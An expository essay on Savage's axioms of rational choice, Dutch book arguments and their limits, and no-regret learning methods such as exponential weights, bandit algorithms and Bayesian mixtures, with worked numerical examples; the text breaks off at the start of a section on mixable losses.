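# No-regret learning and calibration as computable substitutes for decision-theoretic coherence

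## What the axioms of rational choice were meant to secure

No-regret learning and calibration are two standards of performance for a person or program that makes a long series of decisions or forecasts. A learner meets the no-regret standard if its total loss stays close to that of the best rule in some fixed class. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which it announces a 70 per cent chance of rain. Statisticians, game theorists and computer scientists have found methods that meet both standards on any sequence of events and that a computer can run in finite time. These methods may therefore serve some of the purposes of an older ideal, expected utility theory, which requires a rational agent to be coherent. A coherent agent's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms, and its degrees of belief satisfy the laws of probability. No finite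 reasoner can be fully coherent. Whether the newer standards can substitute for coherence depends on what coherence was supposed to achieve.

### Expected utility and Savage's axioms

The best-known version of the theory comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) describes every decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a full description of whatever the person is unsure about, a consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and, beside it, a sixth, unbroken egg that may be rotten. The numbers in brackets below are illustrative utilities, which measure how much the cook values each consequence.

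| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs lost (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, a good egg wasted (7) | five-egg omelet (8) |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of its utilities in each state, weighted by the probability of that state. If the egg is rotten with probability q, using the bowl, the saucer or the bin has expected utility 10 − 10q, 9 − 2q or 7 + q, respectively. The cook should use the bowl when q is below 1/8, the saucer when q is between 1/8 and 2/3, and the bin when q is above 2/3.

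Savage started from a person's preferences among acts. He proved that if those preferences satisfy his axioms, each event can be assigned a probability and each consequence a utility so that the person weakly prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The probabilities and utilities are derived from the preferences, so the theory depends on the axioms.

Savage's first axiom is that preference is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, given any two acts, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if he ranks f at least as high as g and g at least as high as h, he ranks f at least as high as h. Savage defended transitivity by introspection. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt the same discomfort as when he noticed a contradiction among his beliefs, and when he reconsidered, he found that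 he no longer held at least one of the preferences. His case for completeness was weaker. He granted that people vacillate, and only conjectured that a theory with incomparable acts would prove unfruitful.

Under the second axiom, a preference between two acts should not depend on the states in which they have the same outcome. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) illustrates this with a race between horses A, B and C. A bettor compares a ticket that pays $100 if A wins with one that pays $100 if B wins. If both tickets are changed to also pay $100 when C wins, the bettor's preference between them should stay the same.

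Savage introduced this axiom through what he called the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without knowing. Pawitan and Lee object that the businessman compares two acts while the axiom relates four, and that the story instead illustrates dominance. The axiom does relate four acts, but Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, prove that, for complete and transitive preferences, the second axiom is equivalent to case-by-case reasoning of the businessman's kind. The proof that the axiom implies this reasoning takes two steps. The plan "buy if the Republican wins, otherwise don't" differs from not buying only if the Republican wins. The axiom lets the businessman ignore the other case, so the plan is at least as good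 as not buying. Buying in both cases differs from the plan only if the Democrat wins, so by the same reasoning it is at least as good as the plan. By transitivity, buying is at least as good as not buying.

The third axiom is that the ranking of consequences does not depend on which event has occurred. Savage considered a man choosing between a tennis racket and a bathing suit before a picnic, whose preference reverses when he learns there will be no water nearby. Savage argued that this does not violate the axiom, because the racket and the suit are acts. The consequences are experiences, such as a swim with friends or sitting on a hot beach with a new racket, and their ranking does not change. Baccelli and Hartmann show that, given the first axiom, the third is equivalent to a dominance rule. If f gives a consequence at least as good as g's in every case, the person ranks f at least as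 high as g, and strictly higher if f does better in some case that he does not regard as virtually impossible.

The remaining axioms are more technical. One requires the person to choose the same event to bet on whether the prize is a penny or a dollar, another rules out indifference to everything, and the others concern continuity and acts with infinitely many consequences.

### The Dutch book

An older argument for the laws of probability is based on betting. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed it independently in the 1920s. They defined a person's degree of belief in an event as the price at which he would buy or sell a ticket worth 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

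Suppose an agent pays 0.6 for a ticket that returns 1 if it rains and 0.6 for a ticket that returns 1 if it doesn't. It has spent 1.2 and will collect 1, so it loses 0.2 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. More generally, suppose the agent will buy or sell the two tickets at prices p and q. If p + q exceeds 1, a bookmaker can sell the agent both tickets and gain p + q − 1 for certain. If p + q is less than 1, he can buy both from the agent and gain 1 − p − q. He has no certain profit only when the prices add to 1. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that, for finite collections of events, a person's prices are safe from a Dutch book if and only if they obey the laws of probability.

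The argument assumes an agent that will take either side of a bet at its announced price. Pawitan and Lee compare this arrangement to two children sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. But they note that real bettors have no exact price in mind, and that losing 100 dollars may matter more to them than winning 100. Savage similarly objected that the argument requires either infinitesimal stakes or a value of money strictly proportional to its amount, so he preferred to start from preferences among acts of every kind.

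### Five aims

Savage wanted the axioms mainly to "police [his] own decisions for consistency" and to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones. Together, his arguments and the betting argument give five things that coherence was meant to secure.

1. No sure loss. A coherent agent never accepts a set of bets that together cost it money in every state.
2. No dominated choice. An action is dominated if some other available action, or a random mixture of actions, does better whatever happens. The rain bettor's purchase is an example, since keeping the 1.2 would have left it better off in all weathers, but dominance also covers choices in which no money changes hands.
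3. Consistency across menus and times. A single ranking of all acts settles the choice from every menu, so adding or removing an inferior option changes nothing. As for time, Savage considered a person who will find out whether an event B has occurred before choosing between f and g. The best plan made in advance takes g after B exactly when g is at least as good as f given B. For the person to carry out that plan, his later preferences must match his earlier conditional ones, and this is an extra assumption, because Savage's acts and decisions are timeless.
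4. Guidance in a single decision. On the view that probability is long-run frequency, a statement about the chance that France will become a monarchy within ten years has no use in a calculation. On Savage's view it has a number, and from any finite menu the person can pick an act to which he prefers no other.
5. Learning from evidence. Bayes' rule turns a prior probability and an observation into a new probability. For a coin of unknown bias, Savage showed that a person can be very sure in advance that a long run of tosses will lead him to put nearly all his probability close to the true bias. The sureness is his own, however, and his prior is the measure of it.

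### Two complaints

An agent can fully satisfy the axioms only if it knows every logical and mathematical consequence of its beliefs, an assumption called logical omniscience. Savage noted in a 1954 footnote that his rational person cannot be uncertain about any mathematical proposition that a proof could settle. Later in the same chapter, he added that anyone who believed all the consequences of the axioms of mathematics could state the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand. He returned to the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967).

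Thinking also takes time and effort. Savage proposed to pretend that it doesn't, though he granted that this is far from the truth in complicated situations. The alternative was to treat each calculation as another act to decide on, which he suspected would lead to an infinite regress. Taken literally, his theory has a person choose one policy for their whole life, with provision for every contingency. He called this ridiculous, since nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. In practice, people isolate small problems and apply the axioms to those, and Savage admitted that he had no rule for how to isolate them.

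Savage defended the axioms by comparing them with logic. Nobody believes everything that his beliefs imply, yet people still use logic to find and remove contradictions. The comparison is fair up to a point, but Savage himself described its limit, which is that the axioms don't determine which of two conflicting judgements to give up. Suppose a person regards all 32 results of five coin tosses as equally likely, but also thinks that four or more heads are more probable than heads on the first two tosses. The first event has probability 6/32 and the second 8/32, so he has contradicted himself.

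The trouble is worse when the agent cannot carry out the calculation. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that an agent with a perfectly accurate model of the world may still have to solve a travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through many cities, before it can choose optimally. Bayesian decision theory requires the agent to solve the problem exactly, and gives no guidance on which approximate answer to act on if it can't.

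The other complaint, that coherent beliefs can still be unreasonable, would apply even to someone with unlimited computing power. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a graduate student who is certain that he is among the best economists in the world. He fails his preliminary exams and updates by Bayes' rule. But he gave probability zero to being anything less than supremely gifted, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so he concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognise his ideas. He is deluded, though he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Savage's own mathematics implies the same about a coin. If a person gives probability zero to its bias lying in some range, no run of tosses can change his mind.

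One repair is to forbid probabilities of exactly zero and one. If the student starts with odds of a million to one that he is a genius, and each failed exam is ten times likelier if he is ordinary, six failures bring him to even odds and eight to a hundred to one against. But the repair still allows him to start at 10^100 to one, in which case he needs a hundred failures to reach even odds and is coherent throughout. Gilboa and colleagues trace the problem to the theory's lack of any account of where a prior comes from. They criticize the version common in economics, where a state describes everything that could be relevant, including all the evidence anyone might gather. Information can then update a person's prior but cannot help him choose it. They accept a prior over a limited set of possibilities that the person has met in similar problems before, which is how many statisticians work.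 They also argue that in some situations a person has too little information to settle on any single probability, and that it is not irrational to decline to do so.

### Decisions in rounds

Comparing the student's predictions with his results would show that something was wrong with his predictions. The performance standards start from a record of both, which none of the axioms refers to, and they share the same setting, the repeated protocol.

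In each round, the learner chooses an action or a forecast using only what it has seen so far. Then the outcome appears, and the learner incurs a loss, usually a number between 0 and 1, that depends on its choice and the outcome. The outcomes may arise in any way, including as independent random draws, from a fixed mechanism, or from an opponent who knows the learner's method. The learner therefore needs no prior over sequences of outcomes.

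The learner is compared with a set of experts. An expert is any rule, model or fixed action whose advice the learner can follow: a weather service, a regression equation, or the policy of always carrying an umbrella. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight. With ℓ for the loss, a(t) for the learner's choice in round t, e(t) for the advice of expert e, and y(t) for the outcome, regret after T rounds is

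R(T) = Σ ℓ(a(t), y(t)) − min over e of Σ ℓ(e(t), y(t)),

where both sums run from round 1 to round T and use the outcomes that actually appeared.

Suppose seven of ten mornings are wet, and a learner incurs a loss of 1 whenever it gets soaked or carries an umbrella on a dry day. The expert "always carry" has a total loss of 3, and the expert "never carry" has a total loss of 7. A learner that makes four mistakes has a regret of 1 relative to the better expert, or 0.1 per round. A learner that makes only two mistakes has a regret of −1, because it did better than both experts by switching between them. Regret can be low even when losses are high, since a learner that does as badly as the best expert has zero regret.

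A guarantee on every sequence is an upper limit on regret that holds for each possible sequence of outcomes, rather than only on average. It holds however improbable the sequence is, and even if an opponent picks the sequence to make the learner look worst. Savage's result about the coin is weaker in this respect, since it allows for failure on any set of sequences to which the person's own prior gives little weight. A no-regret learner is one whose regret divided by the number of rounds tends to zero or below on every sequence.

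## How a no-regret learner works

No learner can meet this standard if an opponent can predict its next choice. Suppose there are two actions, and in every round the opponent assigns a loss of 1 to the action the learner is about to take and 0 to the other. After T rounds the learner has lost T. The losses of the two actions also add up to T, so one of them has lost at most T/2. The learner's regret is therefore at least T/2, or half a unit per round, however long the game lasts. Regret is even higher with K > 2 actions because the best may have lost only T/K, as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls this Cover's impossibility result, after the information theorist Thomas Cover.

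A predictable learner can fail even without a malicious opponent. One natural rule, follow the leader, is to take the action with the lowest total loss so far. In *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2025) has students show that this rule works very well when the losses in each round are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and then asks them for a sequence that defeats it. An alternating sequence does so. In round 1, action A loses 1/2 and action B loses nothing. After that, B loses 1 in even rounds and A loses 1 in odd rounds. B has the lower total after round 1, so the learner takes B in round 2 and loses 1. A's total is now 1/2 and B's is 1, so the learner takes A in round 3 and loses 1 again. The learner loses 1 in every later round, while each action loses 1 in only half of them.

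### Why the learner must randomize

If the learner tosses a fair coin to choose between the two actions, the opponent can only guess, and the learner expects to lose T/2 instead of T. This works only if the opponent sets each round's losses without knowing the result of that round's draw. According to *Online Learning* (2019), this one restriction makes the problem solvable, and the losses may still depend on all the earlier draws. *Conditional Universal Consistency* stresses that every rule with a no-regret guarantee must randomize in some situations.

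Expected utility theory gives no reason to randomize. The expected utility of a random mixture of acts is an average of their expected utilities, so it never exceeds that of the best act in the mixture. A coherent agent can therefore always take its top-ranked act. But anyone who knows its prior can then predict its choice and make it lose in every round.

A no-regret learner has to base its probabilities on the actions' past losses. If it tossed a fair coin every round while A never lost and B always did, its expected loss over T rounds would be T/2. Its expected regret would also be T/2, since always choosing A would have lost nothing.

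### Exponential weights

The standard way to adjust the probabilities is the exponential weights algorithm, also known as Hedge. *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) traces it to work by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth and by Vladimir Vovk, beginning in the late 1980s. The learner fixes a positive learning rate η and proceeds as follows.

1. Start: give every expert a prior weight, usually 1.
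2. Draw: pick an expert at random, with probability equal to its share of the total weight, and follow its advice.
3. Observe: see the loss of every expert, including those not picked.
4. Reweight: multiply each expert's weight by exp(−η × its loss), and return to step 2.

After any number of rounds, an expert's weight is its prior weight times exp(−η × its past loss).

This example returns to the umbrella problem with three experts. "Always" carries an umbrella every day, "never" doesn't carry one, and "service" carries one whenever a weather service forecasts rain. With η = ln 2, about 0.69, a loss of 1 halves an expert's weight. The weather service forecasts a dry first day, but it rains that morning. It then correctly forecasts rain on the second morning and dry weather on the third. Each cell gives the values for "always", "never" and "service" in that order.

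| Round | Weights | Probabilities | Losses | Learner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.57, 0.14, 0.29 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.57 |

The learner's expected total loss over the first three rounds is 1.49. The best experts, "always" and "service", have each lost 1, so the learner's expected regret is 0.49. It enters the fourth round with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, and so follows the three experts with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

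### Why the regret stays small

The proof tracks the sum of the experts' weights. When the learner's expected loss is large, experts with much of the weight are losing, so the sum shrinks. But the sum is always at least the best expert's weight, which shrinks only when that expert loses, so the learner cannot keep losing unless the best expert loses too.

Let all losses lie between 0 and 1, and let each of the N experts start with weight 1. W(t) is the sum of the weights after round t, so W(0) = N. The learner's expected loss in round t is m(t), M is the total of these expected losses, and L* is the total loss of the best expert.

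In round t, each weight shrinks by the factor exp(−η × loss). The sum therefore shrinks by the average of these factors, and the learner's own probabilities are the weights in that average. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, limits such an average for any quantity between 0 and 1:

W(t) / W(t−1) ≤ exp(−η m(t) + η²/8).

In the first round of the umbrella example, the sum fell from 3 to 2, a factor of 0.667, and the lemma's limit is 0.669. Multiplying the inequalities for all T rounds gives an upper limit on W(T), and the best expert's weight gives a lower one:

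exp(−η L*) ≤ W(T) ≤ N exp(−η M + η² T/8).

Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

M − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + η T/8.

The left side is the expected regret. On the right, the first term is the price of learning slowly, since a small η leaves weight on bad experts for a long time. The second is the price of reacting too strongly to single rounds. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound is then

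expected regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this result to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, who called the algorithm Hedge.

With ten experts, the regret bound is about 10.7 after 100 rounds and 107 after 10,000, or 0.107 and 0.011 per round. The learning rate falls from 0.43 to 0.043, so a loss of 1 reduces an expert's weight by about 35 per cent in the 100-round case and 4 per cent in the 10,000-round case. The number of experts affects the bound only through its logarithm, so a thousand experts raise the 100-round bound to just 18.6. Each round requires one multiplication per expert, which takes little compute unless there are very many experts.

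The proof makes no assumption about where the losses come from, so it also covers an opponent who reacts to earlier draws. However, it limits only the expected loss, and the actual loss depends on the learner's random draws. Over 10,000 rounds, the actual total has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the expected total by more than 152. This margin also grows only with the square root of T, so the actual regret per round tends to zero or below with probability one.

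A learner that doesn't know T in advance cannot set η this way, and if it keeps η fixed, the bound per round tends to η/8 instead of zero. One remedy is to restart the algorithm for periods of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... rounds, with a new learning rate each time. Seldin shows that the resulting bound is at most about 3.4 times the original. Lowering the rate gradually works better. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) gives a bound of √(T ln N), 1.4 times the original, that holds for every T when the rate in round t is 2√(ln N / t).

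The same argument also bounds the number of mistakes made by a learner that doesn't randomize. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) considers a learner that answers yes-or-no questions by choosing the answer backed by more weight, then multiplies the weight of each mistaken expert by 1 − ε. When the learner errs, at least half the weight was on mistaken experts, so the total weight is multiplied by at most 1 − ε/2. If the best of N experts makes L mistakes, the learner makes at most 2(1 + ε)L + (2 ln N)/ε. Drawing an expert at random instead halves both terms in the bound, which then applies to expected mistakes. With ten experts, ε = 0.1 and L = 100, the bound is 266 mistakes without randomizing and 133 expected mistakes with it.

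### Why no learner can do much better

Suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two actions loses 1. Any learner's expected loss over T rounds is then T/2. But the number of heads in T tosses differs from T/2 by about 0.4√T on average, which is 4 in 100 tosses and 40 in 10,000. The better action therefore loses about T/2 − 0.4√T on average, and the learner's regret, averaged over all sequences of tosses, is about 0.4√T. Since this is an average, every method must have at least that much expected regret on some sequence, so no method can guarantee less.

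For two experts, the exponential weights bound of 0.59√T can be improved a little. Cover found an optimal method in 1967 for games where exactly one of the two experts loses 1 in each round. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) gives an algorithm whose regret is at most 0.4√T plus a constant for any losses between 0 and 1. With many experts, there is no such room for improvement, because if separate coin flips determine each expert's losses, the average advantage of the luckiest expert approaches √(T ln N / 2) as N and T grow, which is exactly the bound for exponential weights.

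All the actions have the same expected loss on sequences like these, so the learner has not made a mistake. One action looks better only because it is picked after the losses are known. As Seldin puts it, the competitor gets K tries and keeps the best, while the algorithm gets one. The learner's regret against the action with the lowest expected loss is zero in this game.

The square-root growth in regret also depends on the kind of loss. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) studies losses that are sufficiently curved, such as the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. The learner announces the weighted average of the experts' forecasts instead of drawing one expert at random. For squared error on forecasts between 0 and 1, its regret against M experts never exceeds 2 ln M, or about 4.6 for ten experts, however many rounds are played.

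With a curved loss such as squared error, a learner can do better by compromising between experts. Suppose one expert always forecasts rain with probability 1, another always forecasts it with probability 0, and a fair coin determines the weather. Each expert has an expected squared error of 1/2 per round. A learner that always forecasts 1/2 has an error of exactly 1/4 per round, so over many rounds it beats both experts by far more than either could gain by luck. A learner that must either carry an umbrella or leave it at home cannot compromise in this way. Mourtada and Maillard also describe the reweighted experts as a posterior distribution, which is exact when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome.

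### Hannan and Blackwell

The first no-regret methods are about three decades older than exponential weights. In 1957, James Hannan, one of their two inventors, published a study of a player who faces the same game repeatedly. *Applications of Play Against Past Strategies in Repetitions of a Game* (Chen, 1997) describes his benchmark as the result of the best simple strategy for someone who knows how often the opponent has made each choice. Hannan's method was to add a random amount to each action's past total and then follow the leader. The randomness makes the learner hard to predict when the totals are close.

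According to *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026), Hannan wanted to measure how far a player falls short of Bayes-optimal play. If it rains on 70 per cent of mornings, the best fixed action in hindsight is the one an expected utility maximizer would choose if it assigned rain a probability of 0.7. Hannan's player does nearly as well as this maximizer without knowing the frequency of rain in advance or assuming that the mornings are independent or equally likely to be rainy.

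David Blackwell reached the same result from a more general problem. His *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956) studied repeated games that pay a vector, or list of numbers, in each round. A player may want the average vector to approach some target set, whatever the opponent does. *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) states that the player can approach a target without dents or holes exactly when he can approach every half-space that contains it. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as a line drawn across a sheet of paper. In each round, the player then needs to consider only the boundary that separates the current average from the target.

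This applies to regret when the vector has one entry for each action, equal to the learner's loss minus that action's loss. *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues* (2021) uses the set of all vectors with no positive entry as the target. A learner whose average vector approaches this set has no regret.

A learner can keep its regret low by choosing each action with probability proportional to its total regret so far, ignoring actions whose regret is negative. If the totals are 6 for A and 2 for B, the learner takes A with probability 3/4. If A now loses 1 and B loses nothing, the learner's expected loss is 3/4, so the regret for A changes by 3/4 − 1 = −1/4 and the regret for B by +3/4. Since 6 × (−1/4) + 2 × (3/4) = 0, the expected change is at right angles to the regret built up so far, and the same holds for any other losses. By Pythagoras' theorem, with N actions, the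 squared length of the vector of positive regrets grows by at most N − 1 per round on average. Expected regret after T rounds is therefore at most √((N − 1)T). For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 300, compared with 107 for exponential weights, but the method has no learning rate to set.

*Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010) showed that, conversely, an algorithm for minimizing regret can also solve Blackwell's problem. Calibration is another special case of approachability, so low regret and calibration have a common mathematical basis.

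### Seeing only the loss of the chosen action

Exponential weights needs to know the loss of every expert in every round, but often the learner sees only the result of the action it took. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who observes the effect of the treatment she prescribed but not of those she didn't. These problems are called multi-armed bandits, after slot machines. The learner must sometimes try actions that look inferior, because it can't find out about them any other way.

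Seldin presents the EXP3 algorithm, which runs exponential weights on estimated losses. The estimate for the chosen action is its observed loss divided by the probability of choosing it, and the estimate for every other action is zero. Suppose an action has a loss of 0.6 and the learner chooses it with probability 0.2. The estimate is 3 one time in five and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.6, the true loss. When the learner stops choosing an action, that action's total estimated loss stays the same while the others' totals grow, so its probability rises again and the learner returns to it.

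The estimates are right on average but vary widely, which raises the regret. For K actions over T rounds, the bound becomes √(2KT ln K), which is √K times what the same proof gives when the learner sees every loss. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, it is about 679, or 0.068 per round. Some of this increase is unavoidable. Suppose every action loses 1 with probability 1/2, except one that does so with probability about √(K/T) lower. The learner can try each action only about T/K times, which is too few to tell the better one from the rest. In most rounds it therefore loses about √(K/T) more on average than the better action would, or about √(KT) more in total. A later algorithm, Tsallis-INF, achieves this order of regret.

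The extra regret depends on the number of actions, not on the number of experts advising on them. If N experts recommend among K actions, observing one action's loss gives evidence about every expert who might have recommended it. Seldin's bound for this case is √(2KT ln N) over T rounds. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, going from ten experts to a thousand raises the bound only from 679 to 1,175.

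## Why Bayesian prediction is exponential weighting under logarithmic loss

Bayes' rule is a special case of exponential weights. The experts are statistical models, each of which gives a probability to every possible outcome of the next round, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.8 for rain has a loss of −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 if it rains and −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0 for something that then happens has infinite loss, so the earlier proof for Hedge, which needs losses between 0 and 1, doesn't apply. A shorter proof works instead and gives a much smaller bound.

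### Weights as posterior probabilities

Because logarithms turn products into sums, a model's total loss is minus the logarithm of the product of the probabilities it gave to the successive outcomes. That product is the probability the model gave to the whole sequence. Writing L(i) for the total loss of model i and p(i) for this probability,

L(i) = −ln p(i), so exp(−L(i)) = p(i).

With a learning rate of 1, exponential weighting multiplies each model's prior weight by exp(−L(i)), which equals p(i), the likelihood of model i. By Bayes' rule, dividing this product by the sum of all such products gives the model's posterior probability.

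The learner uses these weights to average the models' probabilities and announces the result, whereas Hedge draws one expert at random. This average is the Bayesian predictive probability, which a coherent person with the same prior over the same models would give to the next outcome. Foster and Rakhlin call the procedure the Bayes mixture predictor.

Suppose model A always gives an event probability 0.8 and model B always gives it 0.3. Both have prior weight 1/2, and the event happens in the first two rounds but not in the third.

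| Round | Weights of A and B | Mixture's forecast | Event happens? | Probability given to the outcome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.550 | yes | 0.550 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.664 | yes | 0.664 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.738 | no | 0.262 | 1.34 |

The mixture's three probabilities multiply to 0.0955. Model A gave the sequence probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and model B gave it 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The average of these two numbers is also 0.0955. The mixture's total loss is 2.35 and model A's is 2.06, so the regret is 0.29.

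### A bound for every sequence

The agreement between the product and the average is no accident, and it is the main step of the proof. Let w(i) be the prior weight of model i, with the prior weights adding to 1, and let S(t) be the sum of prior weight times likelihood after t rounds. In round t, the mixture gives the actual outcome probability S(t)/S(t−1). When these ratios are multiplied over T rounds, everything cancels except S(T)/S(0), and S(0) is 1. The mixture therefore gives the whole sequence probability

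S(T) = Σ w(i) p(i) ≥ w(i) p(i) for every model i.

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

mixture's total loss ≤ L(i) + ln(1/w(i)).

If N models start with equal weights, regret never exceeds ln N, however many rounds there are. In the example, the bound is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The bound holds however the outcomes are generated, even if every model is false.

The regret against a model is exactly the logarithm of the ratio of its posterior weight to its prior weight. In the example, model A starts with weight 0.5 and ends with weight 0.67, so the regret against it is ln(0.67/0.5) = 0.29. Regret comes close to the bound only when the model's posterior weight is close to 1.

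An investor who splits a sum equally among N funds and then leaves it alone ends with at least 1/N of what they would have had by putting the whole sum in the best fund. *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* (2026) notes that the logarithm of accumulated wealth and logarithmic loss are formally equivalent. The bound also applies to file compression, where a lower logarithmic loss means a shorter file, as Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019) point out in *Soft-Bayes*. With 1,024 equally weighted models, the mixture's file is longer than the best model's by at most 10 bits, the number needed to identify one of the 1,024 models.

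The term ln(1/w(i)) limits how much regret a stubborn prior can cause. If the graduate student starts with odds of 10^100 to one that he is a genius, his regret against the model on which he is ordinary is at most 230. At odds of a million to one, the limit is 13.8. If he gives that model probability zero, the limit is infinite, so he has no guarantee.

Bayesian forecasting thus has two separate justifications. One comes from the forecaster's beliefs. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang et al., 2023) shows that if the outcomes come from the mixture, any other forecaster has a higher expected logarithmic loss. The other is the regret bound, which holds even if nobody believes the prior. Here the prior is a set of starting weights.

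### Families with infinitely many models

The bound compares the mixture with single models, and an average of models can do much better than any of them. Suppose A always gives the event probability 0.9, B always gives it 0.1, and the event happens in every other round, starting with the first. A forecaster that always predicts 0.5, the average of the two, loses 69 in 100 rounds. The Bayesian mixture, with equal priors, loses 120, exactly as much as A or B alone. Each time the event happens, the mixture shifts towards A, just before a round in which A is wrong.

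Orseau and colleagues remark that a Bayesian has no reason to compete with such averages, because they lie outside the class of models. Their method updates more slowly. Its regret against the best fixed average of N models is at most 2√(TN ln N) + ln N, or 24 here, compared with 51 for the ordinary mixture. The alternative is to treat every possible average as a model, which makes the number of models infinite.

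Many families in statistics are infinite, such as the possible biases of a coin. A smooth prior gives each bias a weight of zero, so ln(1/w(i)) is infinite. The mixture still performs well because nearly equal biases give nearly equal forecasts. After T tosses, all biases within roughly 1/√T of the best one have likelihoods close to the maximum. This neighbourhood has a prior weight proportional to 1/√T, and the logarithm of the inverse weight is (1/2) ln T plus a constant. In a model with d parameters, the neighbourhood has a width of roughly 1/√T in each of d directions, so its weight is proportional to T^(−d/2) and the regret grows as (d/2) ln T.

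Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, give a more exact version using Laplace's method, which replaces the log-likelihood near its peak by a quadratic curve. Let θ be the parameter value that fits the whole sequence best and I the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss at θ. Then

regret ≈ (1/2) ln det I − (d/2) ln 2π − ln(prior density at θ).

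The entries of I grow in proportion to T, so its determinant grows as T^d. The first term therefore contributes the (d/2) ln T. The prior enters only through its density at θ, which doesn't depend on T.

For a coin, a uniform prior gives (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) as the probability of heads on the next toss. The Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior puts more weight on biases near 0 and 1 and gives (heads + 1/2)/(tosses + 1), known as the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. The table gives each forecaster's regret against the best fixed bias after 100 tosses.

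| Prior | 50 heads | 100 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.08 | 4.62 |
| Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 2.53 | 2.88 |

No forecaster can do much better than the second row on every sequence. For each sequence of 100 tosses, some bias gives that sequence its highest probability, and these highest probabilities add up to about 13.2 over all sequences. A forecaster's probabilities for the sequences must add up to 1, so for at least one sequence its probability is smaller than the best bias's by a factor of at least 13.2. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore ln 13.2 = 2.58. *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026) states this formula, the logarithm of the sum, for any class of models. It also considers the average regret when the outcomes follow one of the models. By that criterion, a Bayesian mixture is exactly minimax optimal whenever a capacity-achieving prior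 exists.

Beta(1/2, 1/2) is the Jeffreys prior for a coin. Jeffreys priors give more weight to regions where a small change in the parameters is easier to detect. According to *Refined Risk Bounds for Unbounded Losses via Transductive Priors* (Qian, Rakhlin and Zhivotovskiy, 2024), Clarke and Barron showed in the 1990s that this prior gives asymptotically optimal expected regret when the data are independent draws from one of the models. Rissanen then replaced independence with the weaker condition that the best-fitting parameters obey the central limit theorem.

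*Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) covers exponential families, which include the coin and the normal distribution. If the best-fitting parameters stay within a closed and bounded convex region inside the parameter space, the regret of a suitable mixture is asymptotically at most (d/2) ln(T/2π) plus a constant that depends on the region. Regret can be higher outside such a region. For example, Beta(1/2, 1/2) has a higher regret after 100 heads in 100 tosses than after 50, because 100 heads put the best-fitting bias at the edge of its range.

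Logistic regression shows why such a restriction matters. It predicts a yes-or-no outcome by multiplying d measurements by coefficients and passing the sum through an S-shaped curve. Qian and colleagues report that a mixture of such curves has regret of order d ln(bT) when the measurements are bounded and the coefficient vector has length at most b. But if the coefficients have no limit and the measurements arrive one at a time, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. They obtain regret of order d ln T with no limit on the coefficients by letting the forecaster know the full set of measurements in advance, though not their order.

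### Mixable losses

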